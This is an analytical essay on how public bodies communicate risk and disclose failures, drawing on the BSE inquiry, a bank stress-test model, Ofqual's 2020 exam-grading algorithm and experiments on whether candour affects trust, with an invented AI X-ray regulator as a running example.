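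The government also left a condition out of some of its reassurances. Officials' view that beef was safe depended on slaughterhouses and others following the precautions properly. The BSE Inquiry found that statements without that condition gave the impression that people could not catch BSE at all. The government also did not tell the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions about the possible risk. Someone cutting up carcasses who believed that BSE could not infect humans had little reason to be careful, so the reassurances probably weakened the precautions that beef's safety depended on. The inquiry found that the widespread belief that BSE did not threaten human life had affected how rigorously people applied the rules.

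The message became more reassuring both before and after it reached ministers. Brown, summarising the inquiry's report for Parliament, said that scientific advisers did not always get full information about how the rules were working in practice, so some of their advice rested on incomplete facts. The inquiry recommended that an advisory committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming the public, and The Independent reported that the inquiry had found this happening repeatedly during the epidemic. According to Brown, ministers then made the mistake of going beyond their officials' advice when they assured the public that beef was safe.

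The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". It found that the government had believed the risk to humans was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. But it also judged that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what it told them about risk. The Irish Times, in *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, reported that the government had misled people but had not lied to them, which is possible because most of the misleading was by omission.

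Brown had a political interest in this account, since he belonged to the Labour government that had replaced the Conservatives in 1997 and was describing his opponents' failures. But Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000) records that his Conservative counterpart, Tim Yeo, accepted the inquiry's criticisms on the day they were published and apologised to the families. Yeo also pointed out that the inquiry's lessons on risk communication relied on hindsight and that it did not blame individuals for following the general policy of reassurance. In the 2001 debate, another MP suggested that senior civil servants had pressed scientists to suppress data. Brown replied that the inquiry had not found this, although agreeing would have suited him politically.

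### What caused the reassurance

Farming interests are an obvious possible reason for understating the risk. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the beef industry and the safety of beef, and tens of thousands of people depended on livestock and meat for their living. The inquiry found that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring farmers at consumers' expense, but this does not rule out a subtler influence. Farmers and the meat trade would have suffered much of the harm from an "over-reaction", so an official could have been protecting the industry while sincerely thinking about public alarm.

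The inquiry put more weight on sincere belief. It found that even people who could see the risk objectively commonly felt, "in their heart of hearts", that BSE would never turn out to kill humans. Such people would make few of the calculations in the rule above, or would make them with a very low q because they thought there was nothing to expose. An honestly optimistic official who thinks there is a 5% chance that BSE will prove dangerous to people expects to lose only 0.8 × 0.05 × 24 = 0.96 by staying silent, against a gain of 6, and so would behave much as a cynic would.

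But sincere belief doesn't fully explain what the government told the public. A minister who thought the risk was remote could also have said that it looked less remote than it had a few years before, and that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses followed the rules. The government's fear of alarm explains much better why the public heard only the reassuring part. Brown quoted the inquiry as saying that the policy's object "was sedation". That is an aim about the public's state of mind, so it amounts to an informal confidence target. It seems likely that this aim determined what the government left out, and that the reassurance felt honest because ministers believed it.

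The delay also mattered, since just over eight years passed between the concerns of February 1988 and the announcement of March 1996. Suppose a body gives a loss one year away a weight of 0.8, and multiplies that weight by 0.8 for each further year. A loss eight years away then has a weight of about 0.17, so a loss of 24 counts as only about 4. This is less than the 6 the body gains by silence, so it does better to stay silent even if exposure is certain. The inquiry did not accuse ministers of reasoning like this. But the example shows why concern for its reputation may not stop a body from understating dangers that take years to appear, since the officials who reassure the public have often left by the time the harm is visible.

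BSE shows that wanting to prevent alarm can lead a government to understate risk, even if it does not lie, but it cannot show how often this happens. Cases that become scandals are a biased sample of cases in which governments reassured people. If BSE had turned out to be harmless to people, an inquiry into the reassurances would have been unlikely, and the same policy might have passed for good management. There is also no comparable ministry that faced the same disease without wanting to prevent alarm. Still, the case suggests that repealing a statutory confidence objective would not be enough, because ministers can want a calm public without being legally required to seek one.

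### When exaggeration pays

Oversight bodies can also gain by overstating risk. People blame regulators much more often for approving a dangerous product than for blocking a useful one. A private evaluator may attract more attention and donations if its findings are frightening. Exaggeration is also hard to expose. If the X-ray regulator warns of a disaster and none happens, it can always claim that the warning prevented it.

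A confidence target does not reliably prevent a regulator from exaggerating a fault. Playing down the fault protects public confidence in the software, but if the target is confidence in the regulator, exaggerating the fault and then dramatically dealing with it may raise that confidence.

Exaggerating a risk can do more harm than keeping quiet about it. In the invented example of 1,000 patients with tumours, doctors find the most tumours if they use the software only on ordinary lungs. They find 20 fewer if the regulator keeps quiet and they go on using it for everyone, and 90 fewer if the regulator frightens them into abandoning it. With less useful software, silence would do more harm than exaggeration, but a body cannot assume that the more alarming wording is always safer.

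In *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, Shapiro and Zeng (2020) analyse a regulator that may be tempted in either direction. A stress test checks whether a bank could survive bad conditions. In their model, the regulator tests one bank twice. The bank has already made a risky loan, and only the regulator can see whether it is a good loan, which is always repaid, or a bad one, on which the borrower may default. If the bank fails the test, it has to raise extra capital, which prevents it from collapsing but dilutes its owners' shares. Before the second test, the bank decides whether to make another risky loan or buy a safe asset.

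The bank doesn't know what kind of regulator it faces. A lenient regulator passes every bank and a strict one fails every bank. A strategic regulator wants the best result for society, and weighs the loans that the economy would lose against the cost of a default. Its first verdict has two effects: it deals with the loan the bank has already made, and it influences what the bank expects from the second test. The second effect can tempt it to give the wrong verdict, and three outcomes are possible:

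- In the soft equilibrium, the regulator passes a bank that should fail. It wants to look lenient so that the bank will lend more later.
- In the tough equilibrium, it fails a bank that should pass. It wants to look strict so that the bank will take fewer risks later.
- In the accurate equilibrium, it does not try to build a reputation, and its verdict matches the quality of the loan.

An equilibrium here is a situation in which neither the bank nor the regulator would gain by changing its behaviour, given what the other is doing. More than one can exist in the same circumstances, because the bank's interpretation of a verdict depends on how it thinks the strategic regulator behaves. Suppose the bank considers the three kinds of regulator equally likely, and 60% of loans are good. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

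| How a strategic regulator marks the first test | Chance it is lenient, after a pass | Chance it is strict, after a fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurately | 63% | 71% |
| Too toughly, failing half the good loans as well | 77% | 59% |
| Too softly, passing half the bad loans as well | 56% | 83% |

These figures are another illustration, not taken from the paper, of how the model's feedback works. If strategic regulators are tough, a pass is stronger evidence of a lenient regulator, so a bank that passes will take more risks. A regulator that worries about risk then has more reason not to give a pass, and becomes tougher still. If strategic regulators are soft, a fail suggests a strict regulator, so a bank that fails will lend less. A regulator that worries about too little lending then has more reason to avoid giving a fail. The expectation of biased verdicts can therefore produce them.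 Shapiro and Zeng show that when an equilibrium with biased verdicts exists alongside the accurate one, society is worse off under the biased one.

They also find that verdicts become less informative when banks have trouble raising capital. A wrong verdict then does less harm, because the bank might not have been able to raise the money anyway. Verdicts become more informative when a bank's failure would do more damage to the rest of the system. If AI oversight works similarly, we should expect less accurate verdicts from a body whose findings rarely change what a developer does, since its mistakes have few immediate consequences.

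Shapiro and Zeng concede that there is little direct evidence that regulators behave strategically in this way, but they see much indirect evidence. They compare the soft equilibrium to the European Union's 2016 stress test, which gave no pass or fail grades and found only one bank short of capital, one the market already knew was in trouble. It later emerged that an exception granted to Deutsche Bank had made it look stronger. They also cite Agarwal and colleagues, who found in 2014 that American state regulators, out of concern for the local economy, gave banks higher ratings than federal regulators did, and that more banks failed as a result. This is the best evidence, because it compares two kinds of regulator. As evidence of toughness, they point to the United States, where critics have often complained that the scenarios were harsh and that regulators would not show banks the model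 behind the test. But a harsh test may simply be prudent, and the complaints do not establish that any sound bank failed the test.

The model differs from the BSE case in whose opinion matters. Morrison and White's regulator worried about what depositors would think of its competence. In Shapiro and Zeng's model, deposits are fully insured, so depositors have no reason to run, and the regulator cares only about how the bank will react. An AI regulator has both audiences. It may want developers to think it is strict, so that they test their systems carefully, and want patients to think the approved systems are safe. If it publishes a single verdict, it cannot overstate the risk to make developers careful without alarming patients, or understate it to calm patients without reassuring developers. If it gives developers a private report and the public a summary, it can overstate the risk in the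 report and understate it in the summary.

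## The exam-grading algorithms of 2020

Unlike Britain's agriculture ministers, who had no legal duty to keep people confident in beef, Ofqual had a legal duty to promote confidence in qualifications. In March 2020 the government closed England's schools because of Covid-19 and cancelled the summer's exams, so the regulator used a statistical model to produce grades for pupils who had sat no exam. Pupils received their A-level results, which decide most university places, on 13 August. The Independent reported that the model had lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers predicted. Ofqual and the government abandoned the model on 17 August.

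### How the model set grades

Ofqual asked schools for the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each exam and the pupil's rank in the class for that subject. It trusted the rankings more than the grades. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ofqual (2025) describes research in which teachers' predictions were right about half the time, too high about a third of the time and too low about a sixth of the time. Teachers were better at ranking pupils. The correlation between their rankings and pupils' actual performance was between 0.76 and 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

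For most classes, the model used the teachers' ranking and ignored their grades. It started from the school's past results in the subject and adjusted them up or down if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse than earlier pupils at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. It then assigned the resulting set of grades from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

Here is an example that leaves out the adjustment. A class has 25 pupils, and the teachers' predictions are invented:

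| Grade | School's past results | Pupils predicted this grade | Pupils given this grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A* | 8% | 3 | 2 |
| A | 20% | 6 | 5 |
| B | 32% | 9 | 8 |
| C | 24% | 6 | 6 |
| D | 12% | 1 | 3 |
| E | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| U (fail) | 4% | 0 | 1 |

These teachers were only slightly generous, but ten of the 25 pupils get a lower grade than predicted because the extra high grades add up down the ranking. The pupil ranked last fails, whatever the teacher predicted, because one pupil in 25 failed in earlier years. If the class had unusually good GCSE results, the adjustment might remove the fail, but that pupil's own results would count only as part of the class's record.

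Ofqual had considered starting from the teachers' grades and changing them only where the statistics made them implausible. Its expert advisers were initially divided, but most came to favour starting from the statistics, because starting from teachers' grades would have let schools that graded generously keep those grades. Ofqual also decided not to allow for whether a school's results had been improving.

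Small classes were the exception, because past results are a poor guide to how a class of three will perform. The model used teachers' grades unchanged in very small classes and gave them extra weight in other classes of fewer than 15.

### How accurate the grades were

Ofqual tested 11 or 12 models by using each to predict the results of 2019, when pupils had sat real exams, and chose the most accurate. Ofqual's research director, Michelle Meadows, told the House of Commons Education Committee that on average 98% of A-level grades and 96% of GCSE grades were accurate to within one grade (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). The usual benchmark for an assessment is 90%. But accuracy to within one grade is a loose standard. In the example above, 24 of the 25 pupils are within one grade of their teacher's prediction, but nine of those 24 have dropped a grade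 and might have missed a university place as a result.

The model predicted the exact grade much less often. Huy Duong, who had been warning Ofqual since April with data from a school in Oxford, read the test results when Ofqual published them on results day. By Duong's account, the best model got about 35% of A-level biology grades and about 50% of French grades wrong. Duong gave these figures in a reply to Sherwood (2021), in *An A\*, in Reputation Management*, an article critical of Ofqual's conduct. Dennis Sherwood adds that the exam grades used in the test were only 75% reliable. If so, even a model that gave every pupil the grade they deserved would have matched only about three-quarters of the exam grades. By that standard, the biology figure is respectable but the French one is still poor. The test, which used 2019 results, also could not measure how much error mistaken rankings would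 cause, because exam boards did not routinely collect teachers' estimates before 2020.

Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, gave the committee an example of how grades can look right nationally but seem wrong to the pupils who get them. If 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A, each reasonably expects an A, but in a normal year 200 of them would get a B in the exam. To keep the national results steady, the model had to select 200 pupils to receive a B.

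If the model in Taylor's example could not tell these pupils apart and chose at random, 160 of the 200 it lowered would have got an A in the exam, and 160 of the 800 who kept their A would have got a B, making 320 wrong grades. Giving everyone an A would produce only 200 wrong grades, although there would be far too many As. The model grades individuals at least as accurately as giving everyone an A only if at least half of the pupils it lowers would have got a B. It might manage this with good rankings, but keeping standards steady and grading each pupil accurately are different aims, and Ofqual had been told to pursue both.

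### Who lost

Private schools benefited from the exception for small classes, while large colleges had most of their grades standardised. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor admits that Ofqual knew about this and could not find a solution. Ofqual still preferred the model to unadjusted teachers' grades, which would have given private schools a bigger advantage.

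Strong pupils at schools with weak past results were also at risk. Ofqual estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades, but it could not tell in advance which grades to change, so it left them to the appeals process. The 0.2% covered only results that looked anomalous, not the ordinary errors that Duong counted. Someone who heard only the smaller figure would have had far too much confidence in any particular grade.

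People disagreed most about poorer pupils. Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, quoted government figures showing that, for grades C and above, the difference between teachers' grades and the model's was 10.42% for pupils from lower socioeconomic groups and 8.34% for those from higher ones. Meadows replied that the final grade is what counts, and that the gaps between groups had changed no more than in earlier years. Both could be right, because if teachers had overestimated poorer pupils by more, a model that restored the usual pattern would have lowered their grades by more. But a steady gap between groups does not show that the model lowered the right pupils' grades within each group.

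Adults and home-educated pupils often had no school to vouch for them, and some got no grade. Ofqual estimated that about 3,300 such candidates received an A-level grade, fewer than in a normal year.

### From the direction to the reversal

| Date in 2020 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 March | Ofqual sends its options to the Department for Education and recommends holding exams |
| 18 March | The government announces that it will close schools and cancel exams |
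| 31 March | Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directs Ofqual to produce calculated grades with a similar spread to previous years |
| 3 April | Ofqual tells schools what to submit |
| 21 July | Ofqual presents some details of the model at a symposium |
| 13 August | Pupils get their A-level results, and Ofqual publishes the full method |
| 15 August | Ofqual publishes rules for appeals based on mock exams, then removes them that night |
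| 17 August | The government announces that teachers' grades will stand |

When Scotland withdrew its calculated grades, Williamson responded by promising that pupils in England could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual had advised him that this was risky, since few pupils had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions. By the weekend, Taylor expected the new appeals to give 85% or 90% of candidates their teachers' grade and leave a small minority without it. Ofqual concluded that the only orderly course was to give everyone their teachers' grades.

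Pupils then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's (Ofqual, 2021). This rule corrected many grades that were too low and none that were too high, so it was bound to push results up. The new grades were more popular with the pupils whose grades rose, but nobody can say whether they were more accurate than the old ones, because the exams never took place.

### Whether confidence decided the method

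Taylor later said that concern for public confidence had led to the choice of a model. In a 2021 report that Sherwood quotes, he wrote that Ofqual had proposed two approaches. One was to hold socially distanced exams. The other was to issue leaving certificates with teachers' grades, making clear that these were not equivalent to A-levels. According to Taylor, the government thought neither "would command public confidence".

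The documents support only part of this. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 GCSE and A/AS level exam series* (2020), the options paper of 16 March, does recommend exams. But its shortlist of three also includes statistically adjusted teacher estimates, which is roughly what happened. The leaving certificate is the last of eight further options in an annex, all of which Ofqual thought less likely to meet its objectives. Sherwood accuses Taylor of presenting a discarded idea as a recommendation in order to shift the blame.

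The evidence Ofqual gave the inquiry in 2025 is more favourable to Taylor. It shows that Ofqual's staff, when commenting on the department's draft advice to Williamson, added the certificate as an alternative and noted that it might "command more public confidence and be less open to challenge" than adjusted grades. The department then cut the options from six to three in its final paper and left the certificate out. So Ofqual did suggest the certificate, though not as its preferred option, and Williamson may never have considered it seriously.

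In September 2020, Taylor gave MPs different reasons for ruling out exams, citing lost schooling and parents' likely worries about sending children back into school. A parent who fears infection lacks confidence in the safety of the exam hall, which is different from doubting the grades. Taylor also told MPs that he could not give more detail about how ministers had decided. His later account may be true, but the documents from the time do not confirm it.

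Officials foresaw the trouble. The options paper warned that the public would probably see adjusted grades as "a statistical fix", and that it would be "challenging, if not impossible" to make them fair to every pupil. But the paper also aimed to maintain standards in order to protect confidence in GCSEs and A-levels. An employer in 2035 needs a B from 2020 to mean what a B usually means. Ofqual's duty therefore favoured the certificate if "the public" meant that summer's pupils, and the model if it meant everyone who would rely on their grades later.

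The duty also did little to stop a plan that Ofqual doubted the public would accept. Ofqual had to take the direction of 31 March into account but did not have to follow it. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual could refuse to follow a direction that contradicted its legal duties, and he listed public confidence as one of them. But he also thought it would have been improper to refuse on the grounds that the public would never trust the result. Ofqual's board decided to give the direction significant weight and act on it.

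### What the public heard

In early April, Ofqual's expert group discussed a paper which expected these grades to be less reliable than usual and the public to have less confidence in them. The paper also warned that people might read too much into the model's results. It assumed that Ofqual would address this through communication rather than by changing the method or the way it reported grades. The government had already promised that the grades would look the same as any other year's on a pupil's permanent record. This protected pupils from employers who might discount a 2020 grade, but it also meant that the grades would look more certain on the certificate than Ofqual knew they were, so Ofqual would have to explain the uncertainty elsewhere.

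Ofqual was frank with ministers but told the public less. In a paper for a ministerial group on 1 May, it warned of widespread dissatisfaction and a risk to public confidence, and in a briefing for the prime minister's office on 7 August, it described the danger to unusually strong pupils. In July the Education Committee called on Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could examine it, but Ofqual held back the full details until results day.

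The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of the models used across the UK, gives several reasons why the exam regulators did not publish their full methods in advance. These include the short time they had to develop the models, a wish not to make students anxious, and concern that teachers would change their grades if they knew how the model worked. The review also concludes that the regulators did not fully communicate the models' limitations and the uncertainty in their results.

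Each of these reasons explains only part of the delay. The concern about teachers was sound in April, but schools had finished submitting grades by about the middle of June. Taylor told MPs that from then on Ofqual held back details that would have let some pupils work out their grades before everyone else. That is a good reason to withhold the formula and the definition of a small class, but it does not explain why Ofqual withheld the error rates. Knowing how often the model got French grades wrong would not have helped pupils work out their own. Lack of time may explain some of this, because Ofqual was still working on the model while trying to explain it. The remaining reason, the wish to avoid anxiety, resembles the motive in the BSE case, but it is impossible to say how much it contributed.

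Withholding the details did not keep the outcome secret. Duong used a single slide shown at the July symposium to estimate that the model would lower nearly 40% of A-level grades. The Guardian reported this on 7 August, six days before the results. An oversight body that withholds technical details to keep bad news quiet can easily underestimate what one determined outsider can work out from a fragment of them.

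Duong thinks Ofqual hid the error rates because it knew the public would not accept them. The Office for Statistics Regulation is more generous, saying that the teams at all the exam bodies "acted with honesty and integrity". Its review is weaker evidence than a full public inquiry would be, because it relied on meetings with the regulators and public documents, and did not set out to judge whether any of them had performed well. But Ofqual's warnings to ministers fit the generous view fairly well. Officials who wanted to conceal the problem would be unlikely to have described it to the people who could have stopped the scheme. They seem to have believed that the model was the fairest choice left and that appeals would deal with its worst results, much as ministers had sincerely believed that beef was safe.

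The Office for Statistics Regulation describes its role as upholding public confidence in statistics, and it worried that the episode would make public bodies less willing to use models. It suggests that more discussion of the model's limits might have supported confidence in the results. Sherwood expects that publishing the details in March would have caused an uproar. If Sherwood is right, that is a better argument for publishing than the one about confidence, because an uproar in spring would have left months to arrange something else, or at least to persuade universities to hold places for pupils who wanted to sit an exam in the autumn. The uproar came in August, when pupils were already losing their places.

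The clearest case of Ofqual acting for the sake of confidence came on Saturday 15 August. It published its rules for appeals based on mock exams at about three that afternoon, after agreeing them with the department and, as Ofqual understood it, with Williamson's office. That evening Williamson telephoned to say that the rules were not government policy. Taylor defended them, but the board met at about ten o'clock and Ofqual took them down, saying only that it was considering its options. When Halfon asked why an independent regulator had done this, Taylor said that "in trying to manage public confidence" Ofqual and the education secretary could not state different policies. He also said Ofqual needed time to negotiate a way out. The silence lasted less than two days, but during that time pupils did not know that the regulator and the minister disagreed about how they could appeal.

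### Other causes and other countries

Taylor argues in his written statement that the scheme collapsed because people will not accept a grade they had no chance to influence by taking a fair test, a more basic problem than secrecy. A better algorithm would not have changed this, he says, and better communication probably would not have either. The plan had also relied on autumn exams as a remedy, but he says these were worth little by July because schools had stayed closed for longer than expected and universities had made no arrangements for late entry. Other witnesses suggest that the scheme had become too hard to stop. According to Tes, the school leader Sir Jon Coles told the Covid inquiry that he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles recalled Williamson answering that Coles might be right but that it was too late to do anything.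 Williamson did not remember saying so, but blamed "groupthink" across the UK.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models with similar inputs (teachers' grades, rankings and past attainment). According to Taylor, Scotland gave more weight to teachers' judgements, which is what many of Ofqual's critics wanted. All four countries still had to withdraw their calculated grades and reissue results based on what schools had submitted. Sally Collier wrote in her letter resigning as Ofqual's chief regulator that the approaches had not commanded public confidence anywhere in the UK.

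This is good evidence against the idea that a flaw peculiar to England's formula caused the failure, but much weaker evidence about the effects of secrecy or confidence targets. None of the four regulators published its full method in advance, so the comparison cannot show what early publication would have done. All four also faced the same pandemic, and pupils in one country could see what was happening in the others. Testing the effect of a confidence duty would require a comparable regulator without one. We know from Taylor that concern for confidence shaped particular decisions, such as the removal of the rules on 15 August, but we don't know how much of the collapse would have happened anyway.

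Ireland ran a similar scheme for its Leaving Certificate, the exam taken at the end of secondary school, but removed schools' past results from the model shortly before issuing grades in September 2020. At the end of that month, the government announced that it had found errors in the computer code. One of them had made the model use pupils' weakest results from earlier exams instead of their strongest. The government raised the grades of about 6,100 students who had received lower grades than they should have, and let students who had gained from the errors keep their grades. Ofqual's model, by contrast, was working as designed on results day, but the design could not produce reliable grades for individuals. A regulator may find that kind of flaw harder to disclose than a coding error, because it has no correction to offer.

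### Measuring the damage

The exam bodies and their reviewers agree that the grades failed to command public confidence, but they infer this from the public's anger and the reversal. Neither Taylor's statement nor the summary of the statistics regulator's review gives a survey figure for how far confidence fell. The nearest thing to an earlier measurement is Ofqual's spring consultation, in which 89% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with its aims for adjusting teachers' grades. The respondents had chosen to take part, and they were judging the aims before anyone knew how the method would affect a particular pupil. Taylor concluded that people can easily think a policy is fair overall until it affects them. Sherwood doubts that there was ever an informed consensus to lose. In reply, Helen Thorne cited evidence gathered by the Sutton Trust and others in April and May that students were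 already deeply worried about calculated grades.

Some of the loss of confidence was justified, though a survey figure alone would not have shown this. If the model got about a quarter to a half of grades wrong, depending on the subject, pupils were right to doubt theirs. The widespread belief that it had widened the gap between rich and poor was less well founded, since the regulators' analyses found no such widening.

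In 2025 Ofqual withdrew its statistics on access arrangements, such as extra time for disabled pupils, because they had overstated how many pupils received them. This looks more like self-disclosure than anything Ofqual did in 2020, provided it acted before outsiders exposed the error. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, raised the subject himself in January 2026, in evidence published as the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). In his opening account of Ofqual's work, he told MPs that its past data "did not speak appropriately to the legitimate public questions" in this area, and that Ofqual was now doing better. He offered to say more later in the session, but in his opening he presented the old figures only as unhelpful and did not say that Ofqual had withdrawn them because they were wrong.

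## How disclosing a failure affects trust

A regulator that finds an error in its own work, as Ofqual did in its statistics on access arrangements, will want to know how much trust it would lose by admitting the error. Researchers have run many relevant experiments, but these concern different kinds of bad news. The news may be that a product carries a risk, that a firm the regulator oversees has failed, or that the regulator itself has made a mistake. The X-ray regulator might have to announce all three: the missed tumours, the developer's silence about them, and its own inadequate test.

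Bad news can also affect both people's trust in whoever delivers it and their willingness to use the product, not always in the same direction. A patient with scarred lungs might correctly conclude that the regulator is honest and that a doctor should read her scan.

### Risks in a product

The largest experiments come from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague, reassuring messages about vaccines with clear ones that disclosed either good or bad features. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to get vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. The vague messages did not make people more willing,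 and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Health authorities that were vague in the hope of vaccinating more people would therefore have lost trust without increasing vaccination. The researchers registered their plans in advance and used large representative samples, which makes this some of the best evidence for openness. But the authorities in these messages were describing somebody else's vaccine. They earned credit for candour without admitting any failing of their own, so the X-ray regulator could expect similar credit only for the part of its announcement about the software.

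Openness doesn't always raise trust, even when the news is about a product. In April 2021, British researchers rewrote a message encouraging vaccination, based on the National Health Service's website, to set out risks and uncertainties as well as benefits. They tested the messages on 2,928 UK adults, according to The Communication Initiative. A summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers overall found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and those who felt neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

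Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked 763 vaccine-hesitant Germans to rank four messages by trustworthiness. Almost as many ranked first a message that gave the vaccine's benefits and harms in absolute numbers (28.3%) as one that said only that the vaccine was 90% effective (29.0%). Yet when participants who felt that information had been missing during the pandemic ranked what they had missed, they most often ranked side-effect figures first. It seems that people who want to know about harms don't necessarily trust a message less when it omits them.

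Candour may help only later, when new evidence arrives. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable new research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

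Before this news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced either. Afterwards trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the single figure, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had heard the range would be more trusting roughly 60% of the time. The range was wrong too, since 40% is below it, so admitting uncertainty seems to have limited the loss of trust even when the range missed. However, the representative who gave the single figure also said that the vaccine would significantly reduce infections, while the other only hoped it would, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of false precision from that of optimism.

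An authority can also lose trust by claiming more uncertainty than it has. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its text on vaccines and autism from a clear statement that there was no link to one emphasising that a link could not be ruled out, although the research is fairly clear-cut. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science*, with nearly 3,000 Americans. Those who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the health authority less. Robert Böhm, who led the study, told LISAvienna that authorities should always put uncertainty in the context of the research as a whole and add a clear recommendation. The X-ray regulator could do this by publishing the miss rate together with advice that patients with scarred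 lungs have a doctor read their scans again.

The nearest case outside the laboratory is the AstraZeneca vaccine, which 17 European countries suspended in early 2021 after reports of severe side effects. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* uses a survey of more than 35,000 people in 28 countries that was under way at the time. Hesitancy had been growing steadily since vaccination began, and the controversy added relatively little to it. Trust in the relevant institutions was also declining gradually. The study has the advantage of examining a real suspension, but governments did not suspend the vaccine at random, and the survey ended on 28 March, too early to show whether trust recovered. It also cannot show how people would have reacted if officials had said nothing and journalists had found the cases.

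### Failures by regulated firms

Research on firms mostly concerns "stealing thunder", trial lawyers' term for revealing a damaging fact about yourself or your client before someone else does. *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation* (Struthers and McMinn, 2012) describes an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which participants read that Pepsi's product was making people ill. Participants found the company more credible and likeable when it revealed this itself.

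Researchers seem to disagree about which firms benefit from disclosing their own failures. In three experiments, Fennis and Stroebe (2013, *Softening the blow*) found that consumers trusted a firm with a poor reputation more, and chose it more readily, when it broke bad news itself than when a third party did. For well-regarded firms, it made no difference who broke the news. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (Beldad and colleagues, 2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, seems to show the opposite. When firms disclosed a crisis themselves, trust and willingness to buy were higher for those with a good reputation than for those with a bad one.

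These results are compatible, because Fennis and Stroebe measured how much each firm gained by speaking first, while the Dutch comparison is between the levels of trust that two confessing firms ended up with. Some invented ratings out of 10 show how both can be true:

| Firm's reputation | Trust if others expose the failure | Trust if the firm discloses it | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 7 | 7 | 0 |
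| Poor | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The well-regarded firm ends up with more trust, but only the other firm gains trust by confessing. The Dutch experiment had only about 34 participants for each of its eight versions of the story, so it could easily have missed a difference in gains. It did find that the advantage of self-disclosure depended on the kind of crisis, and that speaking first worked better when a product had caused harm. *How to tell the crisis* (2025), a study of companies that reported their own legal violations, found that the effect of self-reporting depended on the company's record of social responsibility. The effect came through changes in how serious people thought the crisis was and how angry it made them.

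The benefit also shrinks when people see the disclosure as a tactic. In *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016), self-disclosure stopped working once participants knew the company was trying to persuade them. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (Kim and Lee, 2021) collected the views of 286 Koreans on companies that announce their own crises, and some called the practice selfish and irresponsible. In a further experiment with 426 Koreans, self-disclosure still did better than exposure by others, but companies had to follow it with good remedial action to gain credibility.

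This suspicion is partly reasonable. Suppose that half of all firms admit every failure, and the other half admit only those that are about to come out anyway. Both kinds will confess if a journalist already has the story, so a confession helps you tell them apart only when nobody else knows about the failure. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study by Krylova and colleagues in which people found confessors more credible when outsiders were unlikely to have discovered the offence. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, looked for a similar effect by telling some students that another person could reveal the damaging fact. This made no significant difference to the speaker's credibility, but with 180 students divided among six versions,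 the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

In all these experiments, the firm discloses its own failure. A regulator that announces a firm's failure is in the position of the outsider, and the researchers measured what people thought of the firm, not of the outsider. If the regulator tells the X-ray developer that it will publish on Friday, the developer can issue its own frank statement on Thursday and get undeserved credit for it. To prevent this, the regulator could say in its announcement who found the fault and when the developer learned of it.

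### The body's own mistakes

Experiments in which a regulator admits that it approved a dangerous product are hard to find. The closest studies involve individual professionals. Vaughan-Johnston, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and his colleagues ran six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a man named Brian, who was either a politician involved in accepting improper funding or a doctor whose poor care had harmed a patient. Either Brian or an outside party revealed this. In some versions Brian also explained why he was confessing, or how he had found the problem.

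These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, in the main experiment, in which 201 Canadian students read about the politician:

| How the students learned of the offence | Trustworthiness | Expertise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A committee revealed it | 3.76 | 4.66 |
| Brian confessed | 4.75 | 5.40 |
| Brian confessed and explained why | 5.63 | 6.24 |
| Brian confessed and explained how he found it | 5.73 | 6.08 |

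The combined effects across all six experiments were modest. Confessing raised Brian's trustworthiness ratings with an effect size of r = 0.13. If one student heard Brian confess and another heard the news from someone else, the first would rate him as more trustworthy about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The paper gives the same effect size for the further gain from explaining the confession, but its test statistics (6.97 for confessing and 3.61 for explaining) suggest that explaining had only about half the effect. Confessing also made Brian seem slightly more expert, but explaining added nothing to that in the combined results.

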